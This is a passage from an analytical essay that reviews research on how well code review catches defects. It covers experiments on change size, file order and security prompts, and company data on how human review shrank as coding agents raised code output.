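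Differences in definition may also explain why rules of thumb disagree. SmartBear tells teams to expect about 15 defects an hour. The blog Entropic Thoughts, drawing on the 2010 book *Making Software*, gives about 6 an hour at a similar reading speed during the first hour of the day.

### How few Microsoft comments concerned defects

Microsoft's figures are percentages of review comments, not of defects. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, report that only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. The 15% is close to the 14% that Bacchelli and Bird had found in their hand-sorted sample.

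The well-known 15% figure comes from a small sample. In a set of slides, Czerwonka attributes it to *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, by Bosu, Greiler and Bird. The paper is better known for its analysis of 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects, but those were sorted by machine, and only into useful and not useful. The breakdown by type came from interviews in which seven developers classified 145 comments on their own changes, so 15% is about 22 comments.

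The share of comments that concern defects also doesn't give the detection rate. Suppose a reviewer makes seven comments, one reporting a bug and six suggesting naming changes. The share is 14% whether the change has one bug or ten, but the detection rate is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. The title of the paper by Czerwonka and colleagues is therefore stronger than the paper's figure can support.

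The machine-classified comments are more informative about change size. Bosu and colleagues trained a program to identify comments that a change's author would find useful, mainly by checking whether the author later edited code within a line of the comment. The program classified about 65% of comments as useful. That share fell as changes included more files, though Czerwonka and colleagues add that the drop became noticeable only at 20 files or more.

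A lower share of useful comments may mean that reviewers understood less, because questions that helped only the reviewer counted as not useful, and big changes presumably prompt more of these questions. Familiarity with the code was also clearly associated with useful comments. When the reviewer had never reviewed the file before, 32% to 37% of comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% otherwise. A reviewer assigned to an agent's change in an unfamiliar part of the codebase may be at a disadvantage even if the change is small.

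### Review and defects after release

Another approach is to test whether well-reviewed code had fewer defects after release, regardless of what reviewers found. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, examined four releases from three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then tested whether review records helped explain these counts after controlling for size, earlier defects, the number of authors and similar factors.

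Components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In the raw counts for Qt 5.1, 11% of fully reviewed components had a defect after release, compared with 35% of the others. In Qt 5.0 the figures were 18% and 23%, and the difference was not significant. After adjustment for other factors, however, review coverage mattered in Qt 5.0 but not in Qt 5.1.

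McIntosh and colleagues next looked only at components in which every change had been reviewed, leaving out VTK because too few of its components qualified. Components with many changes that nobody had discussed had more defects in all three remaining releases. Changes approved only by their own author were linked to defects in Qt 5.0. Hasty review, the measure closest to SmartBear's speed limit, was linked to defects only in Qt 5.1.

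McIntosh and colleagues counted a review as hasty if the time between upload and approval implied a rate above 200 lines an hour. That time includes any delay before the reviewer opened the change, so the measure misses a reviewer who waited two days and then skimmed. In Qt 5.1, their model predicted one defect in a component once 10% of its changes had hasty reviews. But they rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of one defect could stand for a predicted average of 0.1.

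These results did not hold up well when Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis with the original Qt data and applied it to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of the review measures changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other variables were in the model. Leaving the review measures out reduced the variation in defects that the model explained only from 62% to 61% for Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% for Qt 5.1. Earlier defects, component size and authorship were much more reliable predictors. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

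A second analysis, which mapped how all the variables relate to one another, suggested a reason. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files that already had a history of defects, and that history predicted the later defects. The lack of discussion may have been a symptom of problems in those files rather than a cause of their defects.

The replication is evidence against judging review quality from logs of comments and approval times. It is weaker evidence about whether review itself works, because Chrome requires a review for every change and so has no unreviewed code for comparison.

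### Later tests of the size effect

Google's public guidance sets looser limits than SmartBear's. Under that guidance, 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, according to a survey of such advice in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). The paper also quotes dos Santos and Nunes, who found in 2017 that larger patches did worse on every outcome they used as a sign of effective review. The agreement across several outcomes is reassuring, but all of them were indirect signs of effectiveness.

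*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a 2014 study in which Beller and colleagues counted the changes that review had prompted in two open-source projects. In one project, tasks that touched more files and more code led to more of these changes. The number of corrections per line could still fall as tasks grow. If a change ten times as large draws twice as many corrections, the number per line drops by 80%.

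In the largest recent test, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) collected 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. They recorded which files drew comments and which files developers later changed to fix a bug. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds by about 8.7% that any given file received a comment, which compounds to a 60% reduction over ten additional files.

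The dilution is real, but it has the same ambiguity as the Cisco density, because reviewers of a larger pull request can comment less on each file and still comment more in total. If each file in a two-file pull request has a 20% chance of a comment, adding ten files lowers that chance to about 9% but raises the expected number of files with a comment from 0.4 to 1.1.

In the same projects, files in pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a later bug fix, and files in very small or very large ones were more likely to need one. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests may give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that many small pull requests are urgent repairs to fragile code, which would need further repairs however well anyone reviewed the changes.

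The study uses a broad measure of bugs, counting any file that later featured in a bug fix. That included 56.7% of files at the top of the list, which reviewers usually see first, and only slightly more, 61.5%, at the thirtieth position. With more than half of all files counted as buggy, the measure must include a good deal of ordinary maintenance in busy files. That would blur any effect of review, so the flat middle of the curve is not strong evidence that ten files are as easy to review as two. Files that drew more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, perhaps because troublesome files also draw more comments, as in Qt and Chrome.

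## Controlled experiments on what reviewers miss

Researchers who plant defects in code know how many there are for reviewers to find. To test whether something such as file order affects the detection rate, they assign reviewers at random to different versions of the task, which spreads careful and careless reviewers fairly evenly between the groups.

The researchers had to decide what counted as finding a defect. They generally read every comment and gave credit only if it was in the right place and would have alerted the code's author to the problem. They also chose which defects to plant, and an easier set would have raised every detection rate. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

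### Small and large changes

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested how the size of a change affected reviews by 50 developers, nearly all of them professionals. The code came from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. Each developer first reviewed a 31-line change with 3 defects, then two larger changes in random order, one of 233 lines with 10 defects and one of 490 lines with 9. Each of the larger changes was spread over seven files. The researchers had planted most of the defects, but three in the larger changes were already in the original code. They told participants to look only for correctness errors and set no time limit.

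On average, they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the larger ones. Those figures mix easy and hard defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single kind of error, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the online shop, for example, a function might expect a price and then a discount, but the new code passes the discount first. In the small change, 38 of the 50 developers (76%) found the swapped values. The 490-line change contained two such swaps; 19 developers (38%) found one and 16 (32%) found the other. The researchers tested each swap separately for developers who reviewed the larger change earlier and for those who reviewed it later. In all four tests, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

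This is much better evidence for the size effect than the Cisco charts, because the number of defects is known and the same people read both changes. Tiredness seems unlikely to explain the difference. The small change always came first, but developers who reviewed the 490-line change last found its swaps about as often as those who reviewed it second. A more serious limitation is that the two changes contained different code. In the small one, the faulty call and the function it referred to were close together, so a reviewer could compare them without much searching. That is part of what makes a small change easier to review, but splitting a large change would help with such a defect only if the call and the function ended up in the same piece.

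Reviewers took 24 minutes on average to read the 490-line change, or about 1,230 lines an hour, which is faster than the speed at which SmartBear says people probably aren't looking at the code. They took 27 minutes to read the 233-line change, or about 520 lines an hour, and found 35% of the defects in each. The longer change was largely moved code, while the shorter one had more complicated logic. Lines per hour is evidently a poor guide to how carefully someone is reading, at least when the code differs this much.

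Developers who spent longer found more defects, about one extra for every 15 minutes. But they chose their own pace, and writing up a defect takes time, so finding more defects may partly explain why they spent longer. None of the experiments in this section randomly assigned people to read quickly or slowly, so they don't show how much speed matters by itself.

Developers spent less time and found fewer defects in the second of the larger reviews than in the first, regardless of which change came second. Average time fell from 30 minutes to 21, and the average number of defects found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Based on those averages, developers found 7.4 defects an hour in the first review and 8.6 in the second, so they seem to have found fewer because they stopped sooner. Only 50 of the 92 developers in the study completed all three reviews.

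Baum and colleagues had expected large changes to strain working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. They measured this capacity in 45 of the developers by asking them to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Developers with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that require combining information from several parts of the code, such as the swapped values. The correlation was modest (0.24, where 1 is a perfect match), and for all other defects it was close to zero. They also varied the order of the parts of a change, keeping related parts together in some reviews and scattering them in others. They could not tell whether the order made a difference, and had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants to detect the effect they expected.

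### Defects in the last file

A file's position in the review does seem to affect whether reviewers find its defects. GitHub and similar tools list files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a defect is harder to find in the last file than in the first. They gave 106 participants, most of them software developers, a change of five short Java files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. The researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants by renaming them.

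One defect was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code gave level 2 customers no discount. The defect was found by 34 of 56 participants (61%) when its file came first, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, is roughly 6 to 43 percentage points, so position probably matters, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

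The other defect was a missing "break" statement that doubled the shipping cost for British customers. When it was in the first file, 52% of reviewers found it, compared with 43% when it was in the last. Fregnan and colleagues report no effect of file position for this defect, but the interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favor of the last file to 28 in favor of the first. The result is compatible with no effect and with one as large as the effect for the discount rule.

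Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, possibly because people tend to follow the order in which files are shown. Bacchelli (2022) cites an earlier study in which reviewers began with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files went to the next one in the list. Most of the 106 participants thought a file's position had made no difference to what they found. If reviewers don't notice the effect, they are unlikely to correct for it by starting with a different file.

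In the pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected from 138 Java projects, files shown later drew fewer comments, even after adjustment for the number of changed lines and for whether the file was a test. One possible reason is that files near the end of the alphabet happened to have fewer problems. The file-order experiment rules this out for its own two files, because each appeared in both positions.

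### Looking for the wrong kind of problem

A reviewer can read the faulty line and still miss the defect because they are looking for something else. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines to a system for managing employees' holidays. Each version of the change had one security flaw, and the invitation did not mention security.

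In one version, the code inserted user input directly into a database query, which would let an attacker add commands. Of 80 participants, 52 (65%) found this textbook flaw, known as SQL injection. In the other version, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Only 14 of 66 participants (21%) found that flaw, although checking the input would fix both. Participants who caught the SQL injection often explained that it was common and easy to recognize. About half of each group found an ordinary logic error present in both versions, so the group with the negative number was not simply less careful.

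The researchers then told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. For some people, the problem had been attention. Sixty participants, or 41% of the total, still missed the flaw even though the code was short and they knew it had one.

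*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of such instructions more directly, with 150 participants and a 160-line change for registering users. This time the code had two security flaws. It wrote passwords to an error log in readable form, and it hashed stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group was simply asked to review the change. A second was asked to look for security problems. Two more were asked to do the same with a checklist, either a general one of 22 items or a shorter one with only the items relevant to this change.

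| Request to the reviewer | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

A one-sentence instruction had a very large effect, raising detection of the MD5 flaw by 40 percentage points between the first two groups (95% interval roughly 19 to 60). Braz and colleagues describe reviewers with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The instruction roughly tripled the probability of detecting the MD5 flaw. It raised the probability of detecting the logged password about fifteenfold, but only one person had found that flaw without the instruction.

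The checklists made no significant difference beyond the instruction, even when nearly every item was relevant. They may do more for ordinary defects. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested structured guidance for reviewers, and the Swiss magazine Horizons reports that checklists made the search for errors more efficient in this work. That may mean reviewers found the same number of errors in less time, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

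The registration code had no planted defects apart from the two security flaws, so the experiment could not show whether people who concentrated on security overlooked other things. It therefore doesn't establish that every review should begin with a request to think about security. The 2021 experiment gives some reason to suspect that reviewers who concentrate on security do overlook other defects. None of the participants who went back to look for a security flaw reported the ordinary logic error on that second reading, including those who had missed it the first time, but nobody had asked them to look for it.

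### Adding reviewers

If one person misses most of the defects, a second may catch some of them. The best-known experiment on this question is *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), which followed a team at Lucent Technologies that was building a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months the team held 88 inspections of real code, each covering about 300 lines. For each inspection, the researchers chose at random whether one, two or four people would review the code, and whether they would work as one team or two. They also drew the reviewers at random, mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

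Porter and colleagues did not plant any defects, because the code was going into a product. They could not calculate a detection rate, so they compared the number of defects found per thousand lines, the same measure that caused problems at Cisco. The comparison is much more reliable here because random assignment made buggy units as likely to go to one kind of team as another. They also discarded false alarms and remarks about style, which made up most of what the inspections recorded.

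Single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs, but teams of four did no better than teams of two. Two people working in separate sessions did about as well as two in the same session, so the benefit apparently came from having a second reader and did not depend on the two meeting. In some of the inspections with two teams, the second team began only after the code's author had repaired the defects the first team found. The researchers soon abandoned this arrangement, which produced no clear improvement and, with teams of two, doubled the typical wait for a completed inspection from 10 working days to 20.

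The groups were small. Only 7 inspections had a single reviewer and no second session, because the researchers dropped that arrangement early when it seemed to be performing badly. The timing is unlikely to explain the poor results, since inspections in the project's first months generally found more defects than later ones. The finding that four reviewers are no better than two is less secure, because it compares 13 inspections with 26 and could have missed a moderate advantage. In a simulation, five inspections of each kind had seemed enough to detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate, but the simulation assumed at least 53 defects per thousand lines, and the real inspections typically found 12.

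Before each meeting, reviewers in the study listed the problems they had found alone, and in the typical inspection no defect appeared on more than one list. If two reviewers working independently each catch 60% of the defects, about 43% of the defects they find between them should appear on both lists. If each catches 10%, the overlap should be about 5%. The lack of overlap suggests that each reviewer found only a small share of the defects, although the reviewers may instead have had different specialities and noticed different things.

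Both explanations make it more surprising that four people did not outperform two. Porter and colleagues found that teams of four rejected a larger share of their members' reports at the meeting, and suggested that some of the rejected reports may have been correct. A pull request has no such meeting, so four people reviewing one might do better than teams of four did at Lucent.

### Code that people made with AI, or believe came from AI

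Few experiments so far have had people review AI-written code without AI help. Two from 2026 come close, but neither measures how often reviewers catch coding agents' mistakes.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) is relevant to whether the person who prompted an AI reviews its code better than a colleague would. Its 35 participants found 88.5% of the mutations (small deliberate alterations) in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They averaged 37 seconds per mutation in their own code, 60 in the code produced with the language model, and 109 in the unseen code.

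On these figures, prompting an AI gives people some of the familiarity that comes from writing code by hand, and more than a colleague would start with. But the experiment gave prompters an advantage they would not have when reviewing a coding agent's own mistakes. The researchers altered the code after the participants had worked on it, so a participant could spot a mutation by noticing that a line had changed. Participants attributed 34.3% of the mutations they found in the model's code to remembering the original. An agent's own mistake is there from the beginning, so the prompter has no correct version to remember.

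*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) examined how believing that code came from an AI affects reviewers. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed, but labels in two of the four files credited certain passages to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

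Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 5 seconds (a third) on a six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line passage. Very short passages showed little or no difference. The average distance the eyes jumped between resting points did not change. Khojah and colleagues use this distance to measure thoroughness, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. Several participants said they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they looked at it for longer.

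The belief that AI wrote the code may not have caused the extra time. The label also highlighted the passage on screen and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Either could have held a reader's attention, and 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, the researchers would have needed a similar highlighted note that credited the code to a person.

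The experiment also does not show whether the extra time helped, because the researchers did not count how many of the planted faults participants found. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, but people presumably also keep looking at a fault once they have noticed it.

Beliefs about AI may also affect what reviewers look for. Twelve participants said they judged the labelled code by different criteria. Those with more trust in AI expected its logic to be sound and paid more attention to style and consistency, while those with less trust concentrated on the logic. Given the results on security instructions, this is concerning, because a trusting reviewer may overlook an agent's faulty logic while looking for untidy names. Khojah and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which people shifted their gaze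 from the code to its tests when a change was presented as machine-generated. This shift is less sensible when an agent has written both, as is often the case, because the tests are then not independent of the code.

In a survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026), 64.9% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. But the eye-tracking results suggest that lower trust may lead people to spend more time on a passage without reading it more closely.

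### Changes of several thousand lines

The largest change in the planted-defect experiments above had 490 lines, and the others had fewer than 300, so the experiments provide no detection rate for an agent's 5,000-line pull request. Detection of the swapped values fell by half or more as the change grew from 31 lines to 490, but nobody knows whether it keeps falling at that pace or levels off in larger changes.

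As changes get larger, defects that involve more than one place in the code are the most likely to become harder to find. A change to 7 files has 21 pairs of files that might be inconsistent with each other, and a change to 70 files has 2,415. Reviewers can ignore most of these pairs, but they first have to work out which ones matter. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments in which people found defects faster if they first spent enough time reading through all the code. That first reading takes a minute or two for a short file, but it could take up all the time available for reviewing a change of several thousand lines.

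The effect of file position probably also grows with the number of files. Fregnan and colleagues expected it to, but used five files because a longer task would have made more people abandon the experiment. The same problem generally limits what experiments with volunteers can show about large changes. At the speeds in the jEdit experiment, reading 5,000 lines once would take between 4 and 10 hours. The participants in that experiment cut their reviewing time by a third after less than 40 minutes of work.

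Of these experiments, Lucent's came closest to ordinary working conditions, with professionals inspecting a product at their own company. It also indicates how much time a thorough review of a very large change would take. The typical inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, so 5,000 lines would take about 110 person-hours, split into 17 units of about 300 lines. Even then, the lack of overlap between reviewers suggests that many defects would remain.

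Some features of the experiments probably made participants miss more defects than they would at work. The participants did not know the code and mostly could not run it. In the jEdit experiment they could not look at the rest of the program, although they did not need it to find the defects. A reviewer at the online shop can try a discount, search for other uses of a function or ask the author.

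Other features of the experiments probably raised detection rates. The participants knew that researchers would examine their reviews, and most could expect to work without other changes waiting for them. The least persistent had also dropped out. The results include only 106 of the 372 people who opened the file-order experiment and 150 of the 522 who opened the one with security instructions. The changes also contained unusually many defects. The small jEdit change had 3 in 31 lines, and one participant in that experiment remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Finding an error in the first few minutes gives a reviewer a reason to keep looking. A reviewer who has read 2,000 lines of an agent's code without finding anything wrong has much less reason to read the next 3,000 carefully, and is more like Bainbridge's operators, who had to watch for events that hardly ever happened.

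## Company data on review since coding agents arrived

The volunteers in those experiments had only a few changes to review, and nobody was waiting for the result. At companies, developers keep submitting more code, and their colleagues have to find time to read it. Company records show how reviewers' time, comments and approvals changed as agents took over writing code, though they cannot give a detection rate.

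### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. The company did not limit how much its developers could use the AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

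The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share that the company labelled as created by AI went from almost nothing to about 90%. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into more pieces. It is less clear how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. The estimated average effect ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and chance could explain the two lowest estimates.

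The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to read and, based on the study's averages, about 2.4 times as many lines.

The company kept up mainly by having people review a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end, 32% of pull requests had no human review and only 16% had no AI review, so at least 16% were reviewed by AI but not by a person.

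The percentages understate the shift because the total was growing. If 100 pull requests a month had arrived in early 2025, with the original shares, the numbers would have changed roughly as follows:

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| With human review but no comment | 50 | 145 | 2.9 times |
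| With no human review | 11 | 100 | 9 times |

Reviewers as a group were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before. But there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there was almost no increase per reviewer. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about 3 pull requests a month throughout, while the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is close to the prediction from the capacity calculation. People seem to have had time for a fixed amount of detailed review, and the extra code was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human at all.

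A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and an AI reviewer may have already raised the obvious points. But a reviewer who finds a defect normally reports it in a comment. By April 2026, human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, so they could have reported defects in writing in at most that share. The real share was probably much lower, since only 14% of the Microsoft comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted were about defects. In nearly a third of pull requests, nobody but the author could have caught anything before the merge.

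The delays show the same shift. In 2025, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished, counting from the first commit, rose to about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through the slower process of human review. For pull requests with written human comments, the equivalent time was 63 hours before the increase, peaked near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. Late in the period, the company had also begun to let AI review approve some changes without a person.

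These figures describe one enthusiastic company before and after it adopted AI, with no similar company for comparison. He and his colleagues can therefore say more about AI's effect on a developer's output than about its effect on review. They regard the company as close to a best case for AI adoption, so its gain in output is probably larger than most companies would see. It's harder to say whether its loss of human review was also unusual.

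### What reverts and follow-up fixes can detect

If human reviewers had been catching many bugs, less review should have let more through. He and colleagues checked reverts and later bug fixes and found no deterioration in either.

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, partly because other pull requests grew faster. With AI use, the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Reverts also reflect only some failures, because someone has to notice the problem and trace it to a particular change while that change is still easy to undo. If the online shop's new discount code overcharged a small group of customers by a few pence, the team might find out only months later, when other code depended on the change, and would then patch it rather than revert it.

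The study also found that pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This means that developers seldom used AI to undo earlier changes, perhaps because undoing a change takes little writing. The figure does not measure how often they had to undo changes that AI wrote.

The test of follow-up fixes is more careful. If faulty AI-written code is being merged, the developers who submitted it should soon submit fixes. For each pull request merged after the mandate, the researchers checked whether the same author opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others, with the author, month and size of change held constant.

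That increase in bug fixes doesn't by itself show that AI-labelled changes contain extra bugs, because developers who are busy with AI open more pull requests of every kind, including fixes for bugs unrelated to the earlier change. The researchers therefore ran a placebo test, repeating the comparison with an outcome that defects should not affect. They measured whether the author opened a pull request for a new feature within seven days. New features were 4.8 points more likely after AI-labelled changes, almost the same increase as for bug fixes, which suggests that the authors were simply busier. The direct estimate of the gap between the two increases was 0.3 points, or 0.6 points when the researchers allowed fourteen days, and chance could easily produce either.

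The test could still miss quite a large problem. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of pull requests, and most of those fixes were presumably for bugs the pull request hadn't caused. Judging from the reported p-value, the margin of error on the gap at seven days is about plus or minus 2 percentage points. If 5% of ordinary pull requests need a repair from their author within a week, AI could have raised that to 7%, a 40% increase, without the test detecting it. The test also doesn't count repairs made by another developer, in another repository or after the fourteen days.

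More fundamentally, the test cannot show that losing human review was harmless, because it compares AI-labelled pull requests with others from the same months, when both kinds were getting less human review. After adjustment for author, month and size, people reviewed the two kinds about equally often. If less review let more bugs into both kinds equally, the difference between them would still be zero.

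The study's comparison over time is more informative and less reassuring. With AI use at its April 2026 level, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times higher than without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, which AI makes easier to fix, repairing new ones, or both. He and colleagues could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also classified pull requests by title, and AI writes more uniform titles than people do, so some of the growth may come from fixes that are now easier to recognize.

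### Evidence from several hundred firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers a much wider range of companies. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, and include code activity, calendars and records from Jira, a task-tracking system. The paper is still changing. The often-quoted result that agents raised the amount of code by 30% with no significant rise in finished work comes from the version of 4 August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the figures from the latest version, dated 14 November.

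| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira issues resolved | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The estimates use difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and its average approval time rises from 20 hours to 32. Over the same months, the average at a firm that has not yet adopted them rises from 20 hours to 23. The method treats the 3-hour rise as what would have happened anyway and attributes the other 9 hours to adoption. This is valid only if approval times at the two firms would have changed by the same amount without adoption. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take,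 which varies between firms for reasons unrelated to their growth. But if a firm changes something else when it adopts agents, such as its review rules, the estimate also includes the effect of that change.

Resolved issues are the study's main measure of finished work, because a firm closes an issue once the code is in use. A count of issues could miss growth in their size, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not rise. In August, they could rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work after a firm adopted agents. The November estimate is 13.7%, just above that limit, so it is no longer safe to say there was "no significant rise". The November data cover five more months, which may include better agents or more practised users, and a different set of firms. Even so, finished work grew by less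 than a third as much as the amount of code.

The two diverge in review. Woodruff reports that in the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each lengthened by nearly 60%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. In the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about that version, reports that requested changes nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. The figures for code volume support the claim about size, since a 44% rise in lines and a 35.7% rise in pull requests would make the average pull request only about 6% longer.

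Chen and Stratton explain the results with a model in which AI affects both how fast developers produce drafts and how good the drafts are. In a simplified version, a company's reviewers can do 100 reviews a week and send back one draft in five. Each finished change then takes 1.25 reviews on average, so the company finishes 80 changes a week. With agents, developers submit many more drafts, but reviewers send back two in five. Each finished change now takes 1.67 reviews, so the same reviewers finish only 60 changes a week, even though developers are producing more code.

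Firms can offset this by moving people from writing to reviewing, and apparently they did. By the November version's estimates, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. This shift is limited because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and it takes time for more people to learn it. In a simulation of the next five years, if review continues at its present speed, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The simulation shows how heavily the model's predictions depend on review, but it is a poor guide to 2031 because the paper's estimates changed so much in three months.

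The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, though these reports include only the bugs that somebody noticed and filed. Woodruff had argued earlier the same week that most teams respond to agents by rubber-stamping, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version. Woodruff now thinks reviewers are catching bad drafts and sending them back, so the bottleneck is a sign that review is working. That may be right, but longer reviews and extra comments don't establish that reviewers catch even the same share of defects as before.

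The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since both found that human review of AI-written code was slower and wordier. At the company with the doubling target, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, and drew about 9% more human comments, than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. That company stands out for how much of its code people stopped reviewing. Selection may also contribute to the longer review times, because if a firm lets its easiest changes skip human review, the remaining ones will take longer on average even if reviewers treat each change as before.

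Research on public GitHub activity points to a similar loss between writing and finishing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in software releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity and equal weights for the two (chosen here for illustration), output is

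Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI's contribution and H is people's, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even unlimited A raises it by only 26% if people contribute no more than before.

### Growth at Meta and the AI laboratories

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of "significant" lines per change landed by a human rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that rise to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

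Multiplying the two growth rates, about 2.06 for the length of changes and 1.51 for their number, gives 3.1 times as many lines per developer, but this may overstate the growth. The length figure covers only changes that a human landed. Adams and colleagues do not limit the figure for changes per developer in the same way, so it may include small changes that software landed. Meta's system for approving low-risk changes automatically could also raise the length figure by itself. Suppose a team lands ten changes, nine of 20 lines and one of 400, for an average of 58 lines. If software takes over eight of the small ones, the average for human-landed changes rises to 210 although nobody has written a longer change.

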